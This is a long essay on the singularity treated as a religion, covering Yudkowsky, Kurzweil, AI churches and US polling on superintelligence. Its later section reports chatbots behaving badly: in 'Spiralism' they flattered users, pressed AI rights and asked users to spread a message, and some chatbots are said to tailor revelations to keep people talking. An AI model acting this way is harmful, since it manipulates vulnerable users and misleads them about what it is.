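Geraci prefers to define religion by its function. He follows the historian of religions David Chidester, who describes it as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanism fits this definition, and Geraci calls its apocalyptic strand an "authentic fake", Chidester's term for something fraudulent that still does real religious work, such as giving people a community and a purpose. But the definition also fits much else, including Lanier's essay about which beings belong in the circle of empathy, which is also a negotiation of what it means to be human. By this definition, Lanier and the people he criticises are both religious, so calling a belief religious is no longer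 a criticism.

Sociologists who follow Émile Durkheim look for shared practices, such as worship, rites of passage and moral correction, and belief in the singularity has produced very few of these. The nearest thing to a ritual may be a Facebook group called Singularity 2045, which asked members to send friends or strangers a message about the coming utopia at 8.45 p.m. (20:45) on the first of every month. Believers also form communities through conferences and mailing lists, but so do members of many professions. A handful of people have tried to found AI churches. Some early advocates accepted religious language for their cause, while others forbade it.

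*About the “Singularity”* (The Kenyon Review, 2013) argues that asking whether Kurzweil's idea is true misunderstands prophecy, which, like science fiction, shows what its makers think about human beings. That is a good way to read Kurzweil, but it is too lenient, since he published dates and wanted people to hold him to them.

### Salvation, power and rival sects

Recent critics have focused more on whom belief in the singularity serves than on whether it is a religion. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, describes the outlook of Silicon Valley's billionaires as an ideology of technological salvation. He thinks it appeals to them because it reduces every problem to one that technology can solve, suits companies that have to keep growing, and promises an escape from all limits, including death. His case against settling Mars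 is strong, since the soil is toxic and the air too thin to breathe. His dismissal of the prospect of machines that match people is already dated.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once helped to lead Google's work on AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile Torres proposed the best-known label, TESCREAL. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they group together transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is the hope of spreading minds through the universe, effective altruism is a movement to do as much good as possible with one's money and work, and longtermism gives great weight to the interests of people in the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven share members, funders and ideas, that they descend from the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century, and that they drive the race to build machines with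 general intelligence. They also object on engineering grounds that nobody can test whether a machine meant to do everything is safe, because nobody can say exactly what it should do.

The engineering objection is good and does not depend on the history. The personal links are also real, since Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and later helped inspire longtermism. But the label covers both Sam Altman's backers and Yudkowsky, who wants governments to shut them down, so it does not predict much about what anyone will do. Hughes had reason to object when Torres first used the term, because in his surveys of transhumanists between 2003 and 2007, those on the left outnumbered conservatives and libertarians two to one.

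James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, argued in the magazine *Noema* in December 2025 that prophecies of superintelligence have political effects. They give authority to the few who claim to understand the coming machine, and they draw money towards it and away from other kinds of AI, which helps the prophecies come true. His argument would be just as strong if the prophets were sincere and correct.

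Henry Farrell, a political scientist, had taken the religious comparison further in *The Economist* in December 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then had to take him back. He recalled Henri de Saint-Simon, a French utopian who proposed a religion of progress two centuries ago, with Isaac Newton as its chief saint. Saint-Simon's followers split into feuding sects, and Farrell saw the same kind of schism in AI, between a sect that worships progress and wants to go faster and one that is terrified of the god it expects. Both descend from Vinge's essay and the Extropians' mailing list. Unlike the Rapture joke, this shared origin explains why the fiercest enemies of the AI companies so often come from the same small circle as their founders.

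Farrell complained that the quarrel had drawn attention away from practical questions. Unions, parents and people who live near data centres have since raised several of those questions again, mostly without taking sides in the quarrel.

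## The singularity as a replacement for religion: what early advocates said

Early advocates of the singularity disagreed about whether the idea should take on the role of a religion. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to keep religion out of the project. Max More, Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil wanted a philosophy that would do some of what religion does, such as giving people a purpose and an answer to death. A few others set out to found new religions.

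### Keeping religion out

Yudkowsky wrote in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000, revised April 2001) that the principles "surely are not articles of faith". Four of them define a Singularitarian, and the rest describe what he thought most Singularitarians believed. One of the four, the Principle of Ultratechnology, describes the singularity as a "natural, non-mystical, technologically triggered event".

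He explained this with a joke. Doing something by pressing a button is technology, doing it by chanting a spell is magic, and doing "something really cool" by pressing a button is ultratechnology. More seriously, he called an event natural if it happens because people go out and make it happen, but not if it happens because it is morally necessary or fated. He also required greater-than-human intelligence to come from better hardware, so a new philosophy of life that claimed to raise people to a higher level would not count.

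Yudkowsky did not exclude religious people from being Singularitarians. He asked anyone who believed that the singularity would set off the Christian Armageddon to say so in those words, keeping the natural event and the religious one apart. Anyone whose real aim was to bring about Armageddon should call himself an "Armageddonist". Two people who give money to the same AI laboratory, one to cure diseases and the other to hasten the Second Coming, can both be Singularitarians, provided the engineers would build the same machine for either of them. Yudkowsky thought believers should ideally mention such a motive at most once.

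He was strict because he expected a public movement to attract "a lot of loonies". He also wrote that people had easily distorted or hijacked such powerful ideas in the past. He wanted members to treat anyone who broke the rule as a poser.

Eliezer Yudkowsky meant his Principle of Independence to protect Singularitarians against leaders. He wrote that nobody should think that he, Vernor Vinge or the Singularity Institute had any authority over other Singularitarians, beyond what those Singularitarians chose to grant. If all but one of them died in a trucking accident, the survivor would carry on alone. In his example, Alice gives Bob a million dollars for a plan, and Bob hires Carol to carry it out. Bob owes Alice no gratitude and Carol owes Bob no obedience, because all three already shared a goal and are using one another to reach it. He admitted that this principle might reflect his own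 philosophy more than anyone else's.

Scientists have long followed something like his rule about motives. Georges Lemaître, the Belgian priest who proposed what became the Big Bang theory, kept his faith out of his equations and was unhappy when Pope Pius XII treated the theory as support for the doctrine of creation. But the rule is harder to follow in AI than in astronomy, because the people who design a superintelligence have to decide what goals to give it, and religions teach a great deal about which goals are worth having. A believer and an atheist can easily agree on how a chip should work, but they may disagree about whether the machine should help people die when they ask, so both religious belief and the lack of it affect the engineering.

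### Apotheosis

The same document includes a Principle of Apotheosis, or elevation to the rank of a god. Yudkowsky described endless growth for every human being, in a life "without bound, without end", and hoped that even selfish transhumanists would enjoy "upgrading everyone else to godhood". He wrote that 150,000 people die every day, and that he could look any sufferer in the eye because he was working to stop it all. He said this freed him from the ordinary guilt of living comfortably in the West.

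Yudkowsky found in work the relief from guilt that Christians find in forgiveness. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he wrote that every true hacker wants to "code an AI and save the world". He also thought that people who picture the most intelligent being they can imagine will start to reshape themselves in its image, which is close to what Christians have long meant by imitating Christ.

He wrote that this future was "not a promise" and could "never be a promise." Unlike most preachers of an apocalypse, he warned that it might go wrong for everyone, because superintelligences might have no reason to be fond of people and might break them up into spare atoms. He also promised that if he was a fanatic, he would not be a stupid one, and that he would keep his sense of humour and put "That's stupid" ahead of any ideology.

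The most religious part of his thinking was an argument about intelligence. It ran roughly like this:

1. Anyone in the past who reasoned about what ultimately matters lacked arguments that people have found since, and so got the answer wrong.
2. People today probably lack some equally deep arguments, and so are probably wrong too.
3. A greater intelligence could find those arguments.
4. Until people know what ultimately matters, they should therefore value intelligence and try to create more of it.

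The conclusion also depends on the premise that a mind which discovers what is good will pursue it. Believers in God can take this for granted, since they hold that he is all-knowing and perfectly good. Yudkowsky had once been sure that a superintelligent machine would be super-ethical. By the 2001 revision he still thought this probably true but said that matters had become "a bit more complicated", and he later gave the premise up altogether. Without it, whether a superintelligence is good depends on whoever builds it.

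His attempt to keep the word free of religious associations had little effect on outsiders. Jordan (2006), in *Apologia for Transhumanist Religion*, listed Singularitarianism among the small religions that had grown out of transhumanism, and he meant it kindly. Twenty years later, Shullenberger (2026), in *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, used Yudkowsky's vocabulary to attack the whole AI industry. Shullenberger called Yudkowsky a prophet and quoted one of his earliest essays, which described the pursuit of superintelligence as "the Interim Meaning of Life". Shullenberger took this to mean that superintelligence was the goal itself and no longer a tool for reaching other goals.

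That reading leaves out the word "interim". Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence as a very ambitious tool for finding out what people should aim at. But he could hardly expect a newspaper reader to notice this after he had written about godhood and the meaning of life. His rule also made the project less appealing to believers, who make up most of the American public, because it let them help only if they kept quiet about their reasons.

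### A philosophy that does some of religion's work

Max More proposed a replacement for religion in his 1990 essay *Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist Philosophy*, ten years before Yudkowsky's principles. He thought religion had lasted because it gives people meaning, but he objected that it requires faith and obedience to a superior being in return. He wanted a philosophy in which people find meaning in their own improvement, a process with no final stage. "No more gods, no more faith, no more timid holding back," he wrote near the end. He also wanted people to outgrow worship, so he did not offer a machine to worship in God's place.

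Bostrom was more polite. The *Transhumanist FAQ*, which he and others wrote in 1999, said in a passage Jordan quotes that transhumanism was not a religion but "might serve a few of the same functions". It offered direction, purpose and the hope of achieving something greater than the present human condition. Supporters could keep their religion, but transhumanism would rely on science and reasoned effort in this world, where religious believers rely on supernatural help.

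In a later version of the FAQ, Bostrom also criticised secular philosophies. He wrote that before transhumanism people could hope to escape death only through reincarnation or resurrection, and that those who believed in neither had invented reasons for thinking death was not so bad. He called such beliefs "deathism" and thought they had become dangerous, because they encouraged people to accept what medicine might one day prevent. He also thought that living literally for ever might prove impossible, since the matter and energy within reach may be finite, and that anyone who preferred to die should be free to do so.

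Kurzweil went further in the chapter "Ich bin ein Singularitarian" of *The Singularity Is Near*. The writer George Gilder had called his views a substitute for people who had lost their traditional faith. Kurzweil answered that he had started by studying trends to time his inventions, and that being a Singularitarian was a matter of understanding, not faith. He agreed with More that the world did not need another dogma or cult. A few pages later, he includes a conversation in which Bill Gates tells him that his optimism is almost a religious faith, and he replies, "Yes, well, we need a new religion."

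Kurzweil and Gates then design a religion. It would keep the respect for consciousness that Kurzweil takes from traditional religion and Gates identifies with the Golden Rule, and add the importance of knowledge from the arts and sciences. When Gates suggests a charismatic leader, Kurzweil answers that "a charismatic leader is part of the old model". Gates proposes a charismatic computer instead, and Kurzweil asks whether an operating system would do. Gates, whose company makes Windows, says they already have that. Asked whether the religion has a God, Kurzweil says, "Not yet, but there will be." The book also includes conversations with Charles Darwin, Sigmund Freud and Ned Ludd, so these lines are not a reliable record of what Gates believes.

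Kurzweil meant the remark about God fairly literally. He expected intelligence to spread from Earth until it saturated the universe's matter and energy, at which point the universe would "wake up" and become conscious. Monotheists describe God as having unlimited knowledge, creativity and love, and Kurzweil wrote that evolution moves towards those qualities but never quite reaches them. He therefore called freeing thought from biology an essentially spiritual undertaking.

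This God would have little in common with the one most believers worship. He would not have created the world, and nobody now alive could have prayed to him. Kurzweil was also wrong that rationalising death is a principal role of religion, at least for Christians, because Paul teaches them to regard death as an enemy.

He also contradicts his claim to be free of faith within the same chapter. He says that the only belief he puts forward is that the universe exists, and that everything else is "informed understanding" based on science. But he argues that no instrument could detect consciousness without philosophical assumptions built into it. If so, science alone cannot show that the universe will be conscious, however much computing power it contains.

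Kurzweil's version also fell short of More's and Yudkowsky's standards because it presented the singularity as inevitable. More worried that people who expected the singularity to solve everything would grow passive about present problems. Kurzweil said he shared More's dislike of "passive Singularitarianism", but he also called the singularity the inevitable next step in evolution and wrote that two world wars had not made the slightest dent in the trends behind it. Yudkowsky had classed as destiny anything bound to happen regardless of what people do, so the event that Kurzweil, the best-known Singularitarian, described would not have counted as the singularity under the *Principles*.

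### What Kurzweil gained and lost

Lincoln Cannon, a co-founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, thinks religious language made Kurzweil famous. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Postsecularization Hypothesis*, Cannon (2014) uses him as evidence that religion is changing form rather than dying out. He points out that Kurzweil was already a successful inventor and entrepreneur, but became widely known as a thinker only after he began writing in religious terms. Cannon's most obvious examples are the titles of Kurzweil's best-known books.

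Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) made a far greater stir than his *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990). This is only a rough test of the word "spiritual", because the internet had reached millions of homes in between and Bill Joy attacked the second book in *Wired* a year after it came out. Kurzweil later wrote that, according to *The New York Times*, about ten thousand articles had discussed Joy's essay. Joy's alarmed criticism may have drawn as much attention to Kurzweil as the word "spiritual" did.

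The language also lost Kurzweil respect among scientists. In *When Humans & Machines Merge*, a profile written when he was 61, Gates calls him the best person he knows at predicting the future of AI, while Jaron Lanier calls the singularity "a new religion – and a particularly kooky one at that". Kurzweil was then taking 150 pills a day in the hope of living until technology could preserve him indefinitely, which made him easier to mock.

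A deeper problem with replacing religion with a forecast is that someone whose purpose in life depends on an event in 2045 loses hope of seeing it if it is delayed by fifty years. Most Christians avoid this problem because they do not know when Christ will return and expect to benefit even if they die first. Bostrom's modest claims would hold up fairly well after a delay, since people could still work for longer and healthier lives. Kurzweil's readers risk more disappointment, because he told them that they already had the means to live long enough to live for ever.

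### A religion designed on purpose

Gregory Jordan, of the University of South Florida, thought transhumanists should stop apologising and build a religion. In his 2006 essay he adopted the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's idea that a religion connects people's picture of the world with the way they live. He thought transhumanism already had many of the materials for one. Future people or machines could be "godlike" without being supernatural, evolution could replace the creation story, and the singularity could be the destiny. Freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them was a distinctive practice, though not quite a rite.

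Jordan wanted this religion to be openly artificial. Its members would know that living people had designed it, and would revise its teachings whenever the evidence changed. He answered five objections:

- Religions cause wars. Jordan thinks such wars are really fights between communities, with religion as the label, and that at least one possible transhumanist religion would be harmless.
- Only ancient religions deserve respect. He replies that every religion was new once.
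- Nobody alive is worthy to found one. He replies that Hinduism and Shinto have no single founder, and that people who hope to surpass human nature should not take an ordinary human as their model.
- People are too irrational for it to work. He replies that logic and science already help some people to control their irrationality.
- Secular life is better. He considers this largely a matter of taste, and adds that secular people also have a world view, of which they may be less aware.

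His reply about wars is the weakest, because the possibility of a harmless religion is no comfort if people start a different one. His faith in technology also rests on a poor argument. He reasons that people can describe any state of affairs they want as an arrangement of known or knowable possibilities, so with enough knowledge and power they could bring it about. But people can want things that physics rules out, such as a machine that runs forever without fuel, and two people can want incompatible things.

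The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in the 1990s that strict churches are strong because their demands drive away half-hearted members, so those who remain get more from one another. A religion that asks for no sacrifice and plans to keep revising its teachings lacks this advantage. Jordan listed a handful of such religions, including the Church of Virus and the Society for Universal Immortalism, and noted that one of them was already defunct and might have been a joke. He thought it too soon to tell whether any would last, and none has become widely known.

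Terasem, which Martine Rothblatt founded with her wife Bina in 2004, is probably the most developed example. Rothblatt is an American lawyer and entrepreneur who started a satellite radio company and later a drug company. Terasem's four beliefs are that life is purposeful, death is optional, God is technological and love is essential. Its members believe they are making God by building technology that is ever more knowing, powerful and kind. They can also store photographs, videos, letters and answers to questions in a "mindfile", and hope that future software will use it to reconstruct them. Rothblatt calls Terasem a "transreligion", which people can combine with the religion they already have.

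Terasem gives its members something to do, which the philosophies of More and Bostrom mostly do not. But its mindfile offers much less hope than Kurzweil's scanned brain. A program might use a large collection of someone's letters and videos to imitate him well enough to comfort his family, but the collection would leave out most of what he thought and remembered, because people record little of either.

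Cannon does not want to replace his church at all. He thinks Mormonism already teaches what transhumanists hope for, and he has given philosophical support to this view in what he calls the New God Argument:

1. We should trust that humanity will not die out before it develops into something superhuman.
2. Superhumans would have enormous destructive power spread among many hands, so they would probably survive only if they were more compassionate than we are.
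3. They would probably create many worlds like the one they came from.
4. If so, most worlds like ours are created ones, and compassionate superhumans probably made ours.

The last step is simple arithmetic. If each original world leads to 99 copies, a person who cannot tell which kind he lives in should put the chance that his is an original at one in a hundred. This resembles Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. The third step is a guess about beings nobody has met. The second overlooks the possibility that people could survive great destructive power because one ruler takes it away from everybody else. And if the argument works, it makes the old religious problem of suffering worse, because compassionate creators would have copied a past that they knew to be full of plague and slavery.

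Cannon's approach has one advantage over Jordan's and Rothblatt's. Mormon transhumanists already have a congregation, a scripture and people who will bring them food when they are ill, so Cannon only has to explain why they should also care about technology.

### Way of the Future

Anthony Levandowski, who helped to start Google's self-driving car project, registered the first church devoted to worshipping AI, Way of the Future, in California in 2015. According to Epstein's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he told the American tax authorities that it would focus on the "realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". The authorities granted it tax exemption. The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* found that the church reported no activities, assets, income or spending for its first two years.

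In February 2017 Google's self-driving car company sued Uber, Levandowski's new employer, accusing him of taking 14,000 confidential files. On 16 May, Uber threatened to dismiss him if he did not cooperate with the case. The next day he drafted the church's bylaws, which made him its leader until he resigned or died. He later told *Wired* that the coming machine would not cause lightning or hurricanes, but asked what people should call something a billion times smarter than any of them, if not a god.

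Most believers worship God because they think he made them and is good, so great intelligence alone would not earn their worship. Levandowski also argued that humans should prepare for a peaceful handover to machines, and he hinted that those who cooperated might do better under the new rulers than those who resisted. That assumes the machine will care whether people honoured it. It would care only if its designers gave it a wish to be honoured or failed to notice it developing one, and preventing that would be far wiser than starting to worship early.

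People at the time wondered whether the church was a joke, a way to avoid tax or a legal manoeuvre. The dates only partly support the idea of a legal manoeuvre, because Levandowski registered the church well before the lawsuit but did nothing with it until he was in trouble. The church's finances count against tax avoidance. When it closed, he gave its entire balance of $175,172, unchanged since 2017, to the legal fund of the NAACP, the American civil-rights organisation, as The Independent reported. Webb Keane, an anthropologist whom The Revealer interviewed, thought that only Levandowski could say what he had intended. But Keane saw a warning sign in the combination of a self-appointed messenger and hints of punishment for unbelievers.

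Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets and received an 18-month sentence in 2020. Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of it. Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021) cites state and federal records that date the church's dissolution to the end of 2020, while he was still expecting prison, so the pardon was not his reason for closing it. The press did not report the closure until February, and The Revealer dates it to after the pardon.

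Anthony Levandowski relaunched his AI church, Way of the Future, in late 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared. CathNews' *Former Google engineer’s AI church* (2023) quotes him as saying that people were now creating things that could "see everything, be everywhere, know everything". He also said he wanted to give more people a voice in how technologists use AI, and told Bloomberg that the church would help people in rural America to take part. Those aims sound more like a civic association's than a religion's, and are much easier to defend.

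Levandowski claimed that Way of the Future had "a couple thousand people", a figure that Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023) repeated as a reported claim. When a journalist for The Revealer looked for them in late 2024, he found no building, and the only gathering place was a Reddit page with 342 members, himself included. Nobody could confirm that Levandowski had any connection with the page. Its moderator refused an interview, saying "it tells me not to speak to the press". The page had a weekly prayer taken from AI-generated text. *Anden i maskinen* (2026), in the Swedish magazine Fokus, still counted Way of the Future among three new movements that worship AI as a god, but Levandowski has given no public evidence of a working congregation.

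His church had a leader for life, which Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Jordan had all warned against. It gained him enormous publicity but very few visible followers, and it gave everybody who thought the singularity was a cult an example documented in tax filings. By contrast, hundreds of people attended a Lutheran service in Germany in June 2023 led by a ChatGPT avatar on a screen above the altar. They may have come out of curiosity, but the Lutherans already had an established church.

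### Worshipping the machines that exist

The newest AI religions have little to do with the early advocates. The Church of Molt, another of the three that Fokus names, began on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks for their users). Moltbook opened at the end of January 2026, and humans could only watch. Hyde (2026) reports in *Prophet bots* that it had 1.5 million registered accounts within four days, and that the agents seemed to have invented a religion called Crustafarianism, with lobsters in its art.

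The number of accounts is weak evidence of belief. The accounts had produced about 62,000 posts, or one for every 24 accounts, and a person can run many agents and tell them what to write. Language models are also trained on huge amounts of scripture and internet jokes, so a program that produces a mock religion when it has an audience may only be combining the two.

"Spiralism" affected people more seriously. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența Artificială și-a creat propria religie, Spiralismul* summarises an article in The Verge about it. Someone would begin an ordinary conversation with a chatbot, confide in it over many hours, and start to ask about its beliefs. The chatbot would then talk about a mysterious "Spiral", the secrets of the universe and rights for AI, and ask the user to spread the message. Adele Lopez, a researcher who studied it, estimated about 10,000 such cases at one point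 in 2025. Many followed an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model extremely flattering.

Chatbots from different companies used very similar language, which persuaded some users that they had found something real. Developers train these systems on much of the same text, and users copy one another's prompts, which is enough to explain the similarity without a hidden spirit. Lopez's figure is a rough estimate from online posts, but it is several times the membership that Levandowski claimed, even though nobody had registered a church or drafted bylaws.

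Followers of a similar movement, Robotheism, use "sacred prompts" to awaken what they believe is a divine mind in their chatbot. *Social (Cult)ure*, an opinion piece in the student newspaper The Link, calls them victims of "AI psychosis" and warns that AI can produce sermons in bulk and tailor each revelation to the person receiving it. The writer cannot diagnose strangers, and some followers may simply hold an unusual belief. The warning about tailored revelation is still good, because a preacher has to say roughly the same thing to a whole congregation, while a chatbot can tell each user whatever keeps them talking.

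Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that Singularitarians were not "sitting in a circle chanting over a computer". He assumed that chanting at a computer would do nothing. Today's machines respond to words, so the difference he drew between pressing a button and casting a spell is harder for an ordinary user to see, although the causes are still physical. People who use sacred prompts believe that the god is already there, and they are not waiting for a singularity.

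In *The Guru in Your Pocket*, Shipley (2026), a scholar of new religious movements, asks whether something similar is quietly beginning among people who would never call themselves believers. He cites a Pew survey in which about one American adult in ten, and one in five of those under 30, used chatbots for emotional support or advice. People now bring them questions about grief, suffering and the meaning of life that they once took to clergy or therapists. Asking for advice is far from worship, and people who consult a chatbot alone share no creed or meetings. But in a few years chatbots have taken on some of religion's roles without the philosophies or churches that early advocates designed to fill them.

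## What surveys show about public opinion

In 2000, Yudkowsky guessed how the public would react to the singularity without any survey to rely on. Pollsters have since asked Americans many questions about AI, but seldom about the singularity by name. Their questions measure whether people have heard of an idea, whether they expect it to come true, whether they like the prospect, or whether they want somebody to prevent it. People who agree on one of these questions can disagree on another. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil, for example, both think superintelligence is likely, but only Yudkowsky wants governments to stop it.

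### Hearing about it and expecting it

In June 2025, 95 per cent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had heard at least a little about AI. But someone who has heard of ChatGPT may never have come across the argument that machines could improve themselves, so pollsters who ask about superintelligence often explain it first.

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). It published the results three days before its statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. After reading short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI, 49 per cent of respondents thought that developers would build expert-level AI within two years, and 49 per cent expected superhuman AI within five. Few expected expert-level AI to lead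 quickly to superhuman AI (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Many Americans therefore expect the superhuman AI that Vinge forecast but not Good's intelligence explosion.

Americans had given a similar answer two years earlier. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which ran once in 2021 and twice in 2023. Between May and July 2023, the researchers asked 1,099 adults to guess how many years away superintelligence was. Excluding those who said it would never happen, the median guess was five years, or 2028. By the autumn of 2025, half of the Future of Life Institute's sample expected it within five years, or by about 2030. The two surveys counted people differently, but the public's date had moved back by roughly as much time as had passed. Armstrong and Sotala found that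 experts have been pushing back their predictions in the same way for decades.

Answers about the future also depend on the choices that pollsters offer. In April and May 2023, Anthis and colleagues asked 1,169 adults how many years it would take for AI to become sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences such as happiness and suffering. Ten per cent said it would never happen. When asked in the same survey whether AI could *ever* be sentient, with "not sure" as an option, 23.8 per cent said it could not. Since something impossible will never happen, about one person in seven gave inconsistent answers.

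### Liking the prospect

The longest-running American figures come from the Pew Research Center (2026), which asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In its latest survey, of 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026, 52 per cent were more concerned and 9 per cent were more excited, with a margin of error of 1.8 points.

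McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, compare these figures with earlier ones. In 2021, 37 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. The share was 38 per cent in 2022 and rose to 52 per cent in 2023, after ChatGPT's public release. It has hardly changed since, despite rapid progress in AI.

Percentages differ considerably on other questions about whether AI is good. In April 2025, 44 per cent of adults told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good, and 38 per cent said the opposite. When Pew asked in 2024 about AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years, only 17 per cent of the public expected it to be positive, compared with 56 per cent of AI experts, according to The Next Web (2026). The same article reports that 44 per cent expected a benefit in medical care. A national poll published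 on 30 March by Quinnipiac University (2026) again found more concern than excitement, and a slight majority said that AI was developing faster than they had expected.

None of these questions mentions machines smarter than people. Someone who tells Pew they are concerned may be thinking of bad advice from a chatbot, or of their job. In June 2026, 71 per cent of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next twenty years, up from 64 per cent in 2024, and 5 per cent expected more jobs. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, pollsters described advanced AI and then asked people to rate reasons not to develop it. People gave the highest ratings to reasons involving human extinction, loss of human abilities and the concentration of power. The two results do not conflict, because people were answering different questions.

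Survey answers vary widely even on extinction. In the summer of 2023, 47.9 per cent of the AIMS sample agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", while 57.2 per cent agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI systems, so some people seem to have agreed with both. Anthis and colleagues also repeated a question from a YouGov poll about how concerned people were that AI might end the human race. They found 51.5 per cent very or somewhat concerned, where YouGov had found 46 per cent. By March 2025 YouGov's figure was 37 per cent. In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 adults for Yahoo, and Android Central reported that most of them thought AI would surpass ordinary people and might one day destroy humanity, though it is easier to agree that something might happen one day than to say that it worries you.

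### Wanting it stopped

Support for stopping AI depends even more on the wording, because a proposal can be temporary or permanent and can cover one kind of machine or many. The table includes a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults, reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025). The survey was about machines that experience the world from their own point of view, as people do when they see things or feel pain.

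| Proposal | Survey | In favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government regulation that slows AI development | Anthis and colleagues, 2023 | 71.0% |
| A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | Anthis and colleagues, 2023 | 69.1% |
| A ban on general AI that is smarter than humans | Anthis and colleagues, 2023 | 62.9% |
| Developers never building AI with subjective experience | Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | 41% |
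| A government ban on AI with subjective experience | Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | 31% |
| No superhuman AI until proven safe and controllable, or no superhuman AI ever | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 64% |
| An immediate pause on advanced AI until proven safe | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 64% |
| No expert-level AI ever | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 17% |

Most of the opposition to advanced AI is conditional. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 57 per cent opposed developing expert-level AI under current conditions, but 40 of those 57 points came from people who would allow it once developers had shown it was safe and controllable. In the same survey, 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development. If everyone answered both that question and the one about an immediate pause, at least 37 per cent supported both. They may have wanted a pause followed by slow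 development, or they may have approved of anything that sounded careful.

Pollsters' summaries of their own results can also mislead. Fortune quoted Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He got this figure by subtracting the 5 per cent who supported fast, unregulated development, so it includes everyone who was undecided and the 12 per cent who opposed strong regulation. In September 2025 the advocacy group Demand Progress, in its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, giving weapons and blackmail as examples. Sixty-three per cent said yes. Surprisingly, 17 per cent said no, though almost any tool could be used dangerously.

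Questions asked earlier in a survey can also change the result. Anthis and colleagues asked about a ban on sentient AI in both of their 2023 surveys, a few weeks apart. In the general survey, 61.5 per cent supported it, compared with 69.5 per cent in the other, which had more questions about risks to humans. The gap is too wide to be sampling error alone. A year later, Dreksler and colleagues asked about a government ban on AI with subjective experience, and support was less than half as high. One likely reason is that their scale had a neutral point, and 28 per cent either chose it or said they didn't know. The scale that Anthis and colleagues describe had no neutral point, so people with a mild opinion had to agree or disagree.

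Public support for a ban on sentient AI was much higher than forecasters expected. Before the 2021 survey, Anthis and colleagues asked forecasters to predict its results, and the median forecast was 24.4 per cent support, compared with the actual 57.7 per cent. Framing made little difference to support for the six-month pause, which 65.9 per cent backed even when the question presented the critics' view. In 2023, about two thirds wanted to ban robot-human hybrids (67.8 per cent) and AI-enhanced humans (65.8 per cent), which comes close to a majority against transhumanism itself.

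According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the 2025 statement would keep the prohibition in place until there is "strong public buy-in". These uncertainties matter for the statement because its organisers would have to decide which survey question measures that buy-in.

### Are the opponents mainly religious?

Yudkowsky listed televangelists and fundamentalists among the people whose reactions worried him. The American sociologist William Sims Bainbridge (2005) argued in *The Transhuman Heresy* that religions arose because people wanted rewards, such as eternal life, that no human being could give them. He predicted that churches would try to suppress technology that could supply these rewards, because it would end their monopoly.

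He tested the theory on 435 people, recruited first at a transhumanist conference in 2003 and then in classes at religious colleges and a secular university. They read seven short stories about someone planning to use a new technology and judged whether the plan was good. Of the participants, 56.2 per cent said they knew that God existed and had no doubts about it.

| Plan in the story | Approval, no doubt that God exists | Approval, everyone else |
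| --- | --- | --- |
| Recording all one's experiences | 77% | 81% |
| Putting tiny robots in the bloodstream to clean it | 46% | 57% |
| Uploading a personality from questionnaires | 22% | 34% |
| Being frozen and revived later | 13% | 28% |
| Sending a recorded personality to another planet | 11% | 27% |
| Scanning one's mind into a computer, destroying the brain | 10% | 28% |
| Cloning oneself | 5% | 19% |

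Firm believers approved less of every plan, by 13 points on average. Their comments often anticipated the Vatican's objections. Several wrote that a computer could hold a person's thoughts but not the soul, and others that only God gives eternal life. Bainbridge also randomly varied whether the stories described a man or a woman, or an expert or an amateur. These changes made almost no difference, so people's beliefs mattered much more than the details of the case.

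But the table only weakly supports the claim that opponents are mainly religious. Among people with doubts about God, 72 per cent did not approve of the mind scan either. Firm believers were only slightly overrepresented among those who withheld approval, making up about 62 per cent of that group and 56 per cent of the sample. Bainbridge also exaggerated the contrast on purpose by recruiting transhumanists and students at religious colleges, to test his questions on people with strong views. Confidence in the scientific community predicted approval at least as well as religion did. People with a great deal of confidence approved of 42 per cent of the plans on average, compared with 25 per cent for people with hardly any.

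Dreksler and colleagues found that members of the public who rated themselves more religious gave more support to regulating AI with subjective experience now and to banning it. They called this analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests. They compared up to fourteen statements with five personal characteristics, which makes up to 70 tests, and at the usual threshold three or four of those would come out significant by chance. Among the 582 AI researchers they surveyed, the more religious ones were more inclined to want governments to *encourage* such systems, which suggests that religious belief by itself does not produce opposition.

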